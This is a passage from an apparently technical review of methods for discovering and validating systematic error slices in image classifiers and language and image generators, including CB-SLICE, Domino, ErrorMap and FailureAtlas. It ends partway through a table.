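A score near 1 means that a training step on z′ would also reduce the loss on z, and a negative score means that the step would increase that loss. The method then calculates how sensitive S is to each pixel of the training image and draws the result as a map. Bacha and George also tried influence functions instead of the cosine, but these often picked unusual images that were hard to interpret.

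In the experiment with the red square, the most influential training images for a misclassified sheep were sheep with the square, and the map highlighted the square. In another case, the classifier mistook a sheep for a dog. The most harmful training images were a photo of a dalmatian and a photo of both a dog and a sheep. The map highlighted the dog in the second photo.

They checked the maps on 1,000 pairs of small training and test images. They kept only the top-scoring 20% of the pixels in each training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average and trained the model on the result for one step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead, the loss rose by 0.083. The advantage of top-scoring pixels over random ones was statistically clear when they kept up to 60% of the pixels.

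They also varied how common a shortcut was by putting a colored patch on between 0% and 100% of a classifier's training images of dogs. As the share grew, the classifier increasingly labeled ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the highest-scoring pixels in the training images fell inside the patch. But it still recognized dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had one, so ordinary test photos would have produced few errors to trace.

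These were conspicuous, planted patches, and the method explains one test image at a time. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu et al., 2026) extends the approach to models that take both images and text. It uses a sparse autoencoder to trace a training example's influence through individual features to phrases and image regions. In one test, removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of the model's answers, while removing the 256 most active ones changed 8.3%. This extended method applies to both right and wrong answers.

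### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* is designed to make some mistakes easier to trace. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a classifier into two parts. The first part predicts concepts that people have named in advance, such as wing color or beak shape. The second part predicts the class from those concepts alone. Anyone can change a predicted concept and see whether the predicted class changes.

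Developers can train the two parts sequentially, first g and then f on g's predictions, or jointly. Joint training lets the model adapt its version of the concepts to the task. On photos of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, Koh and colleagues measured error rates of 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

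In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that a single misread concept increased the error rate on bird species by 25%. They proposed scores for deciding which concepts an expert should check first, and CB-SLICE started from one of these scores.

### CB-SLICE step by step

CB-SLICE, the method of Konforti and colleagues, takes a trained concept bottleneck model and the validation images that it misclassified. The first step is to find *error-prone concepts*, the ones most likely to have affected the wrong answers. For concept i, the score is

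Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ if cᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ if cᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the probability that g assigns to the concept, and ŷ is the list of class probabilities that f produces. The other two lists are what f would produce if someone set the concept to absent (0) or present (1). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are the same.

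For example, suppose g gives the concept "medium size" a probability of 60%. The classifiers in these tests round each concept to present or absent, so f treats it as present and gives "waterbird" a probability of 80%. If the concept were absent, f would give "waterbird" only 20%. The divergence between the two predictions is 0.83. Setting the concept to present changes nothing, so the score is the 40% probability that it is absent times the divergence, 0.4 × 0.83, or 0.33. A concept that never affects the prediction scores zero.

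Shin and colleagues designed the formula for images whose true concept values are unknown, so it doesn't use them. If g were 99% confident in "medium size", the score would drop to about 0.01, even if the bird were small. The score therefore favors concepts that matter and that the model is unsure about, and it can rank a confident mistake too low. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. On Waterbirds, this filter gave better groups than using all the concepts.

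The second step clusters the misclassified images and leaves out the correct ones. CB-SLICE describes each image by g's confidence in the error-prone concepts and fits a mixture model, as Domino does with CLIP embeddings. The fit minimizes

L_mix + λ (L_true + L_pred)

The first term is small when the images in a group have similar concept predictions. The second is small when an image's true concepts can be inferred accurately from its group, and the third is the same for its predicted concepts. Together they favor groups whose images share the same mismatch between true and predicted concepts, such as small birds that g predicted to be medium-sized. λ determines how strong this preference is.

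In the third step, CB-SLICE looks for the concepts that explain each group. It reuses the first step's formula, this time to measure how much changing a concept would alter the image's probability of belonging to the group. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords. Each keyword also records whether g predicted the concept as present or absent, and the annotations show whether that prediction was right.

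### How well CB-SLICE recovered known slices

The team tested the method on four datasets, each with two known error slices. The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs outdoors, and MNIST-Sum, in which the classifier adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. For MNIST-Sum, they colored 90% of the images with two 1s red and included few images with two 2s. The table gives precision at 10 for CB-SLICE and Domino on the same concept bottleneck models.

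| Dataset | CB-SLICE, sequential training | Domino, sequential training | CB-SLICE, joint training | Domino, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78% | 72% | 83% | 62% |
| CelebA | 92% | 63% | 84% | 64% |
| MetaShift | 82% | 70% | 91% | 86% |
| MNIST-Sum | 95% | 44% | 100% | 41% |

GEORGE matched CB-SLICE on MetaShift with sequential training (83%) but did much worse on Waterbirds, scoring 22% and 18%. Spotlight never scored above 20% on these models.

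Part of CB-SLICE's lead probably comes from clustering only errors, as Konforti and colleagues suggest. Their accuracy figures for the jointly trained Waterbirds model allow a rough check. The two known slices, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, made up about 5% of the validation images but about 48% of the errors. Sorting the errors by true label alone would give a landbird group with about 79% on water and a waterbird group with about 28% on land, an average of about 53%. CB-SLICE's 83% is well above that, so the concepts did help.

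Two features of the comparison favored CB-SLICE. First, the annotated concepts already included the known spurious cues, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds and the color red in MNIST-Sum, so the method did not have to discover them from scratch. Second, CB-SLICE divided the Waterbirds errors into ten groups, while Domino divided the whole validation set into only four, a number the team chose with a standard measure of cluster quality. The score uses the best match for each known slice, so having more groups gave CB-SLICE more chances to find a good match.

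### Why some landbirds on water were misclassified

The concept bottleneck models classified about 80% of landbirds in front of water correctly, so the water, the obvious explanation, can't by itself account for the errors on the others.

In one group of landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, CB-SLICE's keywords pointed to size, which the model had wrongly predicted as medium. In the dataset, about 94% of the images labeled "medium size" show waterbirds and about 5% show landbirds. When the background is also a lake, practically all of them show waterbirds. The training data therefore strongly favor the answer "waterbird" when the model predicts both "medium size" and "lake". A description such as "landbirds on water" would have left out the size error.

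Why the model misread the size is less clear. Most waterbirds in the training images are on water, so water is also correlated with medium size, and g may have used the background as a shortcut for the size concept. Pasting the same birds onto land and checking whether the predicted size changes would help settle this. If it did change, the background would have caused the error after all, but indirectly, through the size concept.

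The team prepared the bird concepts in the same way as Koh and colleagues, who gave all birds of a species the same labels by majority vote. "Medium size" therefore describes the species rather than how large the bird looks in a photo. If g gets the size wrong, the model may have confused the bird with another species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) also found that the concepts such models learn do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A misread concept therefore contributes to the error but may itself have an earlier cause.

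### Misread concepts and rare combinations

In other groups, the model identifies all the keyword concepts correctly, but f still gives the wrong answer. This typically happens when the combination of concepts was rare in training. The two cases are easiest to tell apart in MNIST-Sum.

In one group, the right-hand digit was a 3, but g read it as a 2, so the model answered 5 instead of 6. The keywords included the presence of a 2 and the absence of a 3, which suggests that g was systematically confusing the two digits and not just unsure. More training images of 3s that look like 2s might help.

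In another group, g read two 2s correctly, but f output 5 instead of 4. The training data had only 25 images of two 2s, compared with 250 for most other pairs, and the models got every such image wrong in validation. The same was true of two 1s that weren't red, while the models got every red pair right. More examples of the rare combinations might fix these errors, but better digit recognition wouldn't.

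A similar group in CelebA was blond men without the "big nose" label. About 1.5% of the men fit this description, compared with about 22% of the women, so the classifier had learned to associate the combination with women.

### Limits of the concept approach

CB-SLICE needs concept annotations, so it can't attribute an error to a property that nobody annotated. An automatic source can supply the annotations, as CLIP did for MetaShift, but then the explanation again depends on an outside model.

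The method also works only on concept bottleneck models, which may fail more often than the classifiers people use. For images of waterbirds on land, the ordinary network in these tests was 75.0% accurate, compared with 63.6% for the jointly trained concept model and 47.7% for the sequentially trained one. Some of the errors that CB-SLICE explains may therefore come from the bottleneck. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes several ways to convert an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model, so developers don't always have to train one from scratch. But the converted model can make different mistakes from the original.

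Even in a concept bottleneck model, information can bypass the concepts. For example, a model can encode extra details about the image in its exact confidence in each concept, and f can learn to use them. According to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), a model that does this should respond less when someone corrects its concepts, and the paper's experiments support this. Konforti and colleagues reduced the problem by passing each concept to f only as present or absent.

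The precision figures apply only to slices the team knew about in advance. CB-SLICE also found groups that matched no known slice, such as the 3s misread as 2s. The team had no right answer to score these groups against, so it judged them and their explanations only by looking at examples.

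## Do the discovered groups show where a model really fails?

Developers of slice discovery methods have often judged the groups they find by looking at the top few images in each group and describing what those images share. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, point out that most of these evaluations never check whether the model does worse on the images described. They asked people to describe where a model fails, then measured its accuracy on a wider sample of images that fit each description.

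### A user study of Domino and PlaneSpot

The model was a ResNet-18 that detects objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photos. The researchers planted no errors in it. They chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and used only photos that contained the object, so an error meant the model had missed it. For each object, they took four groups from Domino, which clusters CLIP embeddings, four from PlaneSpot, which clusters the model's own embeddings, and four groups of randomly chosen errors for comparison. This made 60 groups.

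The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw the top 20 images from 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced each group. They wrote one description per group and marked the images that matched it. This produced 180 descriptions, three for each group.

To check a description, the team ranked the test photos of that object with CLIP and picked up to 40 that actually matched the description. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. For 44 descriptions, the team found fewer than 15 matching photos, which was too few. The table shows how many of the other 136 were correct, and its last column covers all 180.

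| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that matched the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even people who saw random errors were right about a third of the time, so the grouping can't account for all of Domino's 73%.

The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages. The ranking stayed the same when the team changed the 20-point threshold or the way they retrieved photos, but the overall share of correct descriptions was 51% in the main analysis, 37% when they compared the matching photos with all photos of the object, and 68% with another way of searching with CLIP.

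A group's coherence did not predict whether its description was correct. Among the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, the rank correlation between the number of matching images and the drop in accuracy was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. This analysis included fewer than 100 descriptions, so a modest correlation could have gone undetected, but a strong one is unlikely.

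People also described the same groups of images differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from the two algorithms, including one that everyone described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed. Two different descriptions can both be correct, so a developer who asks one colleague what a group means may get only one of several plausible answers.

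The study was small and covered one model and one kind of participant. Doctors looking at X-rays might do better than students looking at giraffes. Some of the 44 unchecked descriptions may be of rare situations, where models are often weak. The photos used to check a description came from the same test set as the groups, so they could include some of the errors that had suggested it, which would make the description look more accurate.

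### How a search for errors can mislead

Suppose a classifier recognizes 70% of ducks overall and also 70% of the 200 ducks photographed in snow, so snow makes no difference to its accuracy. It still gets 60 of the snow photos wrong, and an algorithm that looks for groups of similar images with many errors returns 20 of the snow photos, 14 of them wrong. Snow seems to confuse the classifier because every photo in the group shows snow and the accuracy is only 30%, but the classifier gets 134 of the other 180 snow photos right, or 74%.

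A standard significance test on the 20 photos would be even more misleading, because it assumes they were drawn at random, and the algorithm picked them partly because the classifier had got them wrong. A random draw of 20 from the 200 snow photos would include 14 or more errors less than once in 3,000 tries, so the test would indicate a strong effect.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that this selection on errors explains why coherence was a poor guide. They do not consider this selection a malfunction, since the tools are designed to return groups with many errors. The photos of ducks do all show snow, so a better measure of coherence wouldn't help. A developer instead needs to know how the classifier performs on the snow photos the algorithm left out.

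This matters even more for methods that cluster only errors, such as CB-SLICE. Every group has an error rate of 100%, so the group alone can't show how many similar images the model gets right. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that some of their groups reflect noise. They rank groups by how consistent the wrong answers are and how close together the images lie, and they penalize very small groups. The ranking helps a developer decide what to look at first, but a group of snow photos could still rank high.

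No one seems to have published a direct replication of the user study. Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly still score groups against known slices. Chen and colleagues cite the study to explain why error slices have no single right answer, since different people may describe the same images very differently. Yu and colleagues propose manifold compactness to measure coherence without known slices. It differs from the measure in the user study, so it might predict correctness better, but their benchmark scores don't show whether it does.

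### False alarms from testing many groups

A developer who looks at enough groups will find some that seem weak by chance. If the developer tests 200 predefined groups at the 5% level, and none of them affects the model's accuracy, about ten will still look significant. Each will have a name, such as "ducks facing left", and it's usually easy to think of a reason why the model might have trouble with that group.

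The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that a group counts only if its p-value is at most 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real weaknesses. A common alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups reported. It sorts the p-values of all L groups from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which

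p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q · r / L

and reports the first r groups. Here q is the share of false alarms that the developer will accept. With 200 groups and q = 5%, a single finding still needs a p-value of 0.00025, but if 20 groups pass together, the last of them needs only 0.005.

Slice discovery has used such corrections since at least 2018, when *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues) included one in Slice Finder. However, a correction doesn't solve the problem of the snow photos, because the algorithm chose that group's members by looking at the errors. *SubROC* (2025) therefore applies a correction and also splits the data, searching for weak groups in one part and testing them in the other.

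Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much difference it can make to test findings on held-out data. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, 115 questions about documents and checked 34 properties of the questions and documents. In the data used for the search, 20 properties were each associated with an error rate at least 10 percentage points higher or lower. Only one of these differences was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two among 34 tests. It was for a high density of names and similar phrases, which went with an error rate 36 points lower. In the held-out data, the difference was 5 points.

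To see how large a difference can arise by chance, the team also made decoys by shuffling which examples have a property. If 3 of 100 decoys exceed some threshold, then about 3% of the real properties, or one out of 34, should exceed it by chance. The procedure reports a property only if it passes a threshold set this way and then shows a difference of at least 10 points, in the same direction, in the held-out data.

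Strict checks miss real weaknesses when there is little data. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 examples, Repantis and colleagues planted one property that raised the error rate by 15 points, and their procedure confirmed it less than 10% of the time. Confirming it 80% of the time required an increase of about 36 to 47 points. Finding nothing in an audit of this size is therefore weak evidence that a model has no moderate weaknesses.

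### Groups of mislabeled images

Some false groups would pass every test described so far. Suppose a dataset includes 40 photos of grebes, waterbirds that look rather like small ducks, and its labelers marked them all as ducks. A good classifier correctly classifies them all as grebes and scores 0%. The group is coherent, and the effect is far too strong to be chance. The pattern would also hold in new photos labeled by the same people. A developer might therefore report that the classifier fails on "ducks with thin, pointed bills", when the labels are wrong.

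Wrong labels are much more common among a model's errors than in the data as a whole. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the original labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with new ones that other researchers had made from scratch. Judged by the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The rate was 28% among the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one family got wrong. An image that all 66 fail on is therefore more likely to be mislabeled than to be correctly labeled but hard.

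The relationship between these numbers is

θ = π · c / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset, f is the share of images the classifier gets wrong, c is the share of mislabeled images among which the classifier's answer counts as an error, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the errors. The ResNet-50 got about a quarter of the images wrong. The figures therefore imply that it disagreed with the original label on about 63% of the mislabeled images and 20% of the others. Guo did not measure how often the mislabeled images form coherent groups, but confusion between two similar species would tend to produce them.

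The same problem affects tests of language models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 older benchmarks, most of them text-based, on which the leading models of the time already did well. The team read every question that at least one model had got wrong, then corrected wrong answers and dropped unclear questions. On most of these benchmarks, faulty questions or answers accounted for more than half of the apparent failures.

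Some real failures remained after this cleaning, including patterns nobody had noticed before. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Reading only the questions that models got wrong saves a lot of work, but it misses bad labels that match every model's answer.

### Checking new images

The most direct way to test a description is to collect new images that fit it, without looking at the model's results on them, then measure the error rate. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) did this for Domino before the user study. The team ran Domino on two ImageNet classifiers, had other models write descriptions of its groups, and searched a large web collection for matching images. Depending on the captioning method, 33% or 62% of the descriptions made no sense or did not mention the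 right object, and the team left these out.

For the stronger classifier, the remaining descriptions led to failure rates of 7% to 9%, compared with 11% on ImageNet's own validation images. The team concluded that Domino's groups were barely harder than average. That may be too harsh, because a generic description such as "a photo of a banana" led to a failure rate of only 1.3%. Domino's descriptions did point to harder images than that, though the classifier still got most of them right. For example, the description "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" is clear, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

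People did much better when they could check their descriptions as they went. With the team's tool, AdaVision, a user proposes a description, sees how the classifier does on new matching images, and revises the description. The classifier failed on 28% of further images that matched the final descriptions and that users had not seen. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents another interactive tool with a similar step, where users test their idea about a group before deciding whether to keep it.

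The method of finding new images can also bias the result. A CLIP search tends to favor photos in which the object is large and easy to see. In the user study, the model detected 88% of the broccoli in the 100 photos that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% of the broccoli in all the test photos. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared each sample with another they had retrieved in the same way.

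### Finding every member of the described group

If the dataset is large enough, a developer can look for every example that fits the description instead of sampling, including those the model got right. For the ducks, this would mean finding all 200 snow photos instead of the 20 that the algorithm returned. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, a tool that does this for text. The user enters a phrase such as "Muslim", and a language model turns it into a yes-or-no question and answers it for every text in the dataset. A search for the word itself would miss a comment that mentions only Saudi Arabia.

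The team tested SemSlicer on 26 groups in four datasets, whose true members were already known. With the best fully automatic settings, its average F1 score was 71.6%. F1 combines the share of selected texts that belong to the group with the share of the group's texts that were selected, and a perfect selection scores 100%. Annotating 6,000 texts for one group cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

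The selections were imperfect but good enough to show where models did poorly. When measured on their true members, 7 of the 26 groups had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole. SemSlicer identified all seven and raised one false alarm. However, the team tested each group at the 5% level and mentions no correction for testing 26 of them, so one of the seven could be a chance finding. People had also named these groups in advance. Yang and colleagues see SemSlicer as a complement to slice discovery because it can check a group that someone already suspects but doesn't find new groups to check.

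Putting examples in the wrong group usually makes a weakness look smaller. Suppose a model fails on 60% of snow photos and 20% of all others. An automatic tagger marks some photos as snow, but only 70% of the marked photos show snow, and 10% of the unmarked ones do. The measured error rates are then 48% for marked photos and 24% for unmarked ones, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, give a formula that recovers the true rate:

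true error rate = [a · v − b · (1 − u)] / (u + v − 1)

Here a and b are the measured error rates for marked and unmarked photos, u is the share of marked photos that really show snow, and v is the share of unmarked photos that really don't. In the example, the formula gives (0.48 × 0.9 − 0.24 × 0.3) / 0.6, or 60%. It assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The team found that this isn't always true, because a pedestrian who is far away or half hidden, for example, can be hard for both the tagger and the model.

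### Testing whether errors increase with the property

If snow really confuses a classifier, it should make more errors on photos that are clearly snowy than on photos that only might be. GH-ESD, the method of Zhang and colleagues, checks for such a trend. It asks a vision-language model whether each image region fits a description and turns the raw scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

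c = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

It keeps the regions with c above 0.5, sorts them by c, and moves a window along the list. Within each window, it fits a straight line to measure how fast errors increase with c. It accepts the description if the steepest of these lines has a slope above 0.2. Because the method scores correct predictions as well as wrong ones, the snow photos that the classifier gets right would count against the idea that snow is a problem.

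The test accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" as a cause of errors in object detectors. It rejected very distant cars because errors on them showed no consistent trend, and it was inconclusive for cars hidden behind trees because there were too few examples. On the team's benchmark of known slices, the trend test identified real weaknesses somewhat better than a simple error-rate cutoff, with an F1 score 3.7% higher on average.

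Choosing the steepest of many lines brings back part of the multiple-testing problem, especially since a window can contain as few as five regions. A slope of 0.2 is also a lenient threshold, because the error rate rises by only 2 percentage points when c rises by 0.1. The team tried a stricter version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. It did about as well, with an F1 score of 0.78 compared with 0.77, and its results remained stable after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In both versions, c measures the vision-language model's confidence that the description fits, which is not quite the same as the amount of snow.

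## How are the failures of text and image generators sorted into kinds?

A classifier's wrong answer is only a class name, so the methods described so far look for patterns mainly in the inputs. A language model's wrong answer can run to several paragraphs, and the text often shows where the model went wrong. For example, a model that gives the wrong total price for three tickets may have misread the question, multiplied incorrectly, or found the right total and then picked the wrong option from a list. Researchers can distinguish these failures by reading the answer, but not by examining the question alone.

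### ErrorMap step by step

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorts wrong answers by what can be seen in the text. In the first stage of the method, ErrorMap, a language model examines one wrong answer at a time. It receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The other models' answers help because a reference is often just a number or a letter, with no worked solution to compare against.

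The analyst lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement and quotes the relevant passage. The analyst then picks the first major error, because it often causes later ones, and gives it a summary and a short label.

One example task was to solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive integers. The three solutions are the orderings of 10, 10 and 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an older Google model, found all three in its working but gave only (1, 10, 10) as its final answer. It also stopped before checking every possible value. The analyst's label, "Incomplete solution set", fits both faults, but only leaving out the two other solutions made the answer wrong, because the unchecked values yield no more solutions.

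The second stage groups the labels. A language model reads a batch of up to 500 labels, proposes categories with short descriptions, revises them as it reads more batches, and checks the final list for overlaps. It then assigns each label to the one category that fits best. Repeating this within each category produces subcategories, up to three layers deep.

### ErrorAtlas and its 17 categories

To build a general list of failures, the team applied ErrorMap to the results of 83 models on 35 datasets covering mathematics, medicine, programming, tables and the use of software tools. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, about 7,000 in total. The resulting list, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories. The table shows the six most common categories and their shares on three benchmarks of difficult questions (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH).

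| Category | All 35 datasets | Three difficult benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | under 1% |

Missing elements appeared in 31 of the datasets and in 82 of the 83 models, yet the team found little earlier research on them. The ranking depends on the mix of datasets, as the last column of the table shows. The paper's main list is also ordered by prevalence but starts with logical reasoning errors, possibly because the table's percentages give every dataset equal weight. Many of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages may differ for current models.

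Whether an element counts as missing also depends on the reference answer. When a user asked what the Parkinson's drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and described how the drug works. The analyst recorded an omission because the reference also listed 13 inactive ingredients, though some users would have been satisfied with GPT-4o's answer.

The categories can still correct a mistaken idea of what a benchmark measures. About 44% of the errors on the three difficult benchmarks had little to do with reasoning and were closer to technical slips, such as miscalculating or miscounting.

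### How far to trust the labels

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used a second language model to check the first model's analyses, and it accepted 91% of them as correct explanations. Given each error's assigned category and a random alternative, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. But a random alternative is rarely similar to the assigned category, and telling "computation error" from "inappropriate refusal" is much easier than telling "logical reasoning error" from "incomplete reasoning".

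The team also reworded the analyst's instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 25 pairs, the new label named a different error, and in the other 75 the labels differed only in how specific or complete they were. The list of categories was more stable than the individual labels. A rerun with reworded instructions and a larger sample recovered 88% of the original categories, while one with a smaller model and half the sample recovered 52%.

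Even finding the first error is difficult. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well judges do this for agents, language models that carry out tasks in steps using tools. The strongest judge rated 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. The task is easier for ErrorMap's analyst because it usually has access to correct answers.

A judge can also score well by using a shortcut. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied 311 runs of a game-playing agent, each with one error planted by a benchmark's makers. Three general-purpose models found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of runs. Smaller models trained on the benchmark's labels found it almost every time, but in nearly every run the agent's written reasoning happened to stop right after the planted error. When Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning, the trained models' accuracy fell by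 31 to 99 percentage points.

Even when a judge reads an answer correctly, more than one category may fit. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) sorted the errors of twelve models on math problems in eleven languages. One category was for answers that mention a necessary detail and then drop or misuse it, and another was for reasoning that starts well and goes wrong later. Half of the failures showed evidence of more than one category, and the sorting program assigned whichever it checked first. The dropped-detail category accounted for 26% to 76% of failures, depending on the order of the checks. ErrorMap settles such ties by picking the first major error, and a different rule could produce different percentages.

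Beesetty then asked native speakers to judge a sample of the answers. Cohen's κ measures agreement, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The speakers and the judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed closely on which answers were wrong (κ = 0.93) but hardly at all on which had dropped a detail (0.09). A second group of native speakers agreed with the first much better on dropped details (0.66), so people could apply the category fairly consistently. When the same model received the instructions written for people, its agreement with the second group rose to 0.64, so most of the problem was in the original prompt. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), which used seven error categories, also found substantial agreement between human experts and language models (κ ≥ 0.57).

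ErrorMap's categories lack this kind of check on individual answers. Its breakdown of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro resembled an earlier one made by hand, but two breakdowns can have similar totals even if they put many of the answers in different categories.

Faulty questions cause trouble here too, as wrong labels did for image classifiers. In two of Beesetty's problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the statement that one man's puppies had spots. Every model got these versions wrong, and the judge marked the model as having dropped a detail in 27 of 32 cases. The two groups of native speakers did so in only 4 and 8. One speaker noted, without being asked, that the question never mentioned the spots.

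### Active slice discovery

A developer may also start from a single odd mistake and want to find others like it. For example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is farther north than London, and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. The model may have been using cold winters as a spurious cue for latitude. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find the rest of such a group with little human work.

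A person first labels a few examples as inside or outside the group. The algorithm trains a small classifier on those labels, asks the person to label an example the classifier is unsure of, and retrains it. After enough rounds, the classifier sorts the remaining examples by itself. Choosing uncertain examples worked better than choosing random or varied ones.

The team tested this on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. The comments are also annotated with the groups of people they mention and with reactions such as "disagree", and the team used these annotations in place of the person's answers. The algorithm represented each comment by the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, using either raw embeddings or SAE features. The table shows the best results for the "disagree" group, one of the harder ones.

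| Representation | Type of classifier | Accuracy | Comments labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Raw embeddings | Linear | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| SAE features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| SAE features | Linear | 83.0% | 1,000 |

A neural network trained on raw embeddings gave the best result, with labels for only 2% of the available comments, but it needed careful tuning. With the simpler linear classifier, SAE features did better than raw embeddings and needed fewer labels. Finding comments that mention women or Christians took only a few hundred labels, probably because particular words identify them.

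These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how large the group is. If 80% of the comments were outside it, a classifier that labeled every comment as outside would score 80%. The experiment also measured only how well the algorithm recovered existing annotations, not whether a toxicity classifier makes more mistakes on those comments, so these groups may not be error slices.

### FailureAtlas and generated test prompts

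Researchers can test an image generator for any weakness by writing a new prompt. *FineGRAIN* (2025) does this by hand, with 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for failures, so nobody has to name them first.

The FailureAtlas method combines 758 things, such as "dog" or "bridge", with 437 attributes, such as colors, materials and actions, to form prompts. It starts with each thing alone, then adds one attribute, then a second. For each prompt, the generator makes 25 images, and a model that reads images answers multiple-choice questions about what they show. A prompt counts as an error slice if fewer than 80% of the answers match it.

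There are about 7.36 million possible prompts, so the search has to skip most of them. If a generator can't draw a screwdriver, FailureAtlas doesn't test red screwdrivers or wooden ones. This saves time and identifies the simplest prompt that fails. The rule has exceptions, since "a red strawberry" may be easier to draw than "a strawberry", but the team considers them rare. A small network also learns to predict which untested prompts will fail, and testing those first helped the search find failures roughly twice as fast.

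FailureAtlas found 247,430 error slices for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 for SDXL Turbo, two older generators. SDXL Turbo is still the better of the two. It failed on 12% of the single things, compared with 21% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so FailureAtlas tested it on far more of the complicated prompts. As with HiBug2's counts, many of these slices probably share a cause, since related prompts tend to fail together.

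Some failures seem to replace an unusual combination with a more familiar one. SDXL Turbo drew a paper airplane when the prompt asked for a paper helicopter, and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato instead of a pink one. The things and attributes that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew badly were rarer on average in a sample of its training data. But the model also failed on some fairly common ones, such as badminton, and the team did not test whether adding training images would fix the failures.

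The image-reading model is another source of error. It agreed with people on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes. With a cutoff of 80%, a few misjudged images can make a success look like a failure.

Newer generators still fail in recognizable ways. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four commercial systems on 48 difficult prompts. The two best, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2, lost points mainly for wrong counts and distorted shapes, while the other two more often garbled text. The judging was sometimes inconsistent. For one image of a mailbox, the judge model marked the address on the sign as exactly right but also penalized FLUX.2 for garbled characters on the sign.

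### What "computation error" leaves open

A category can be accurate without giving a cause, as can the phrases that describe groups of images. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of description that people often confuse. The table applies these levels to a model that adds 555,555 and 123,456.

| Level | In this example |
|---|---|
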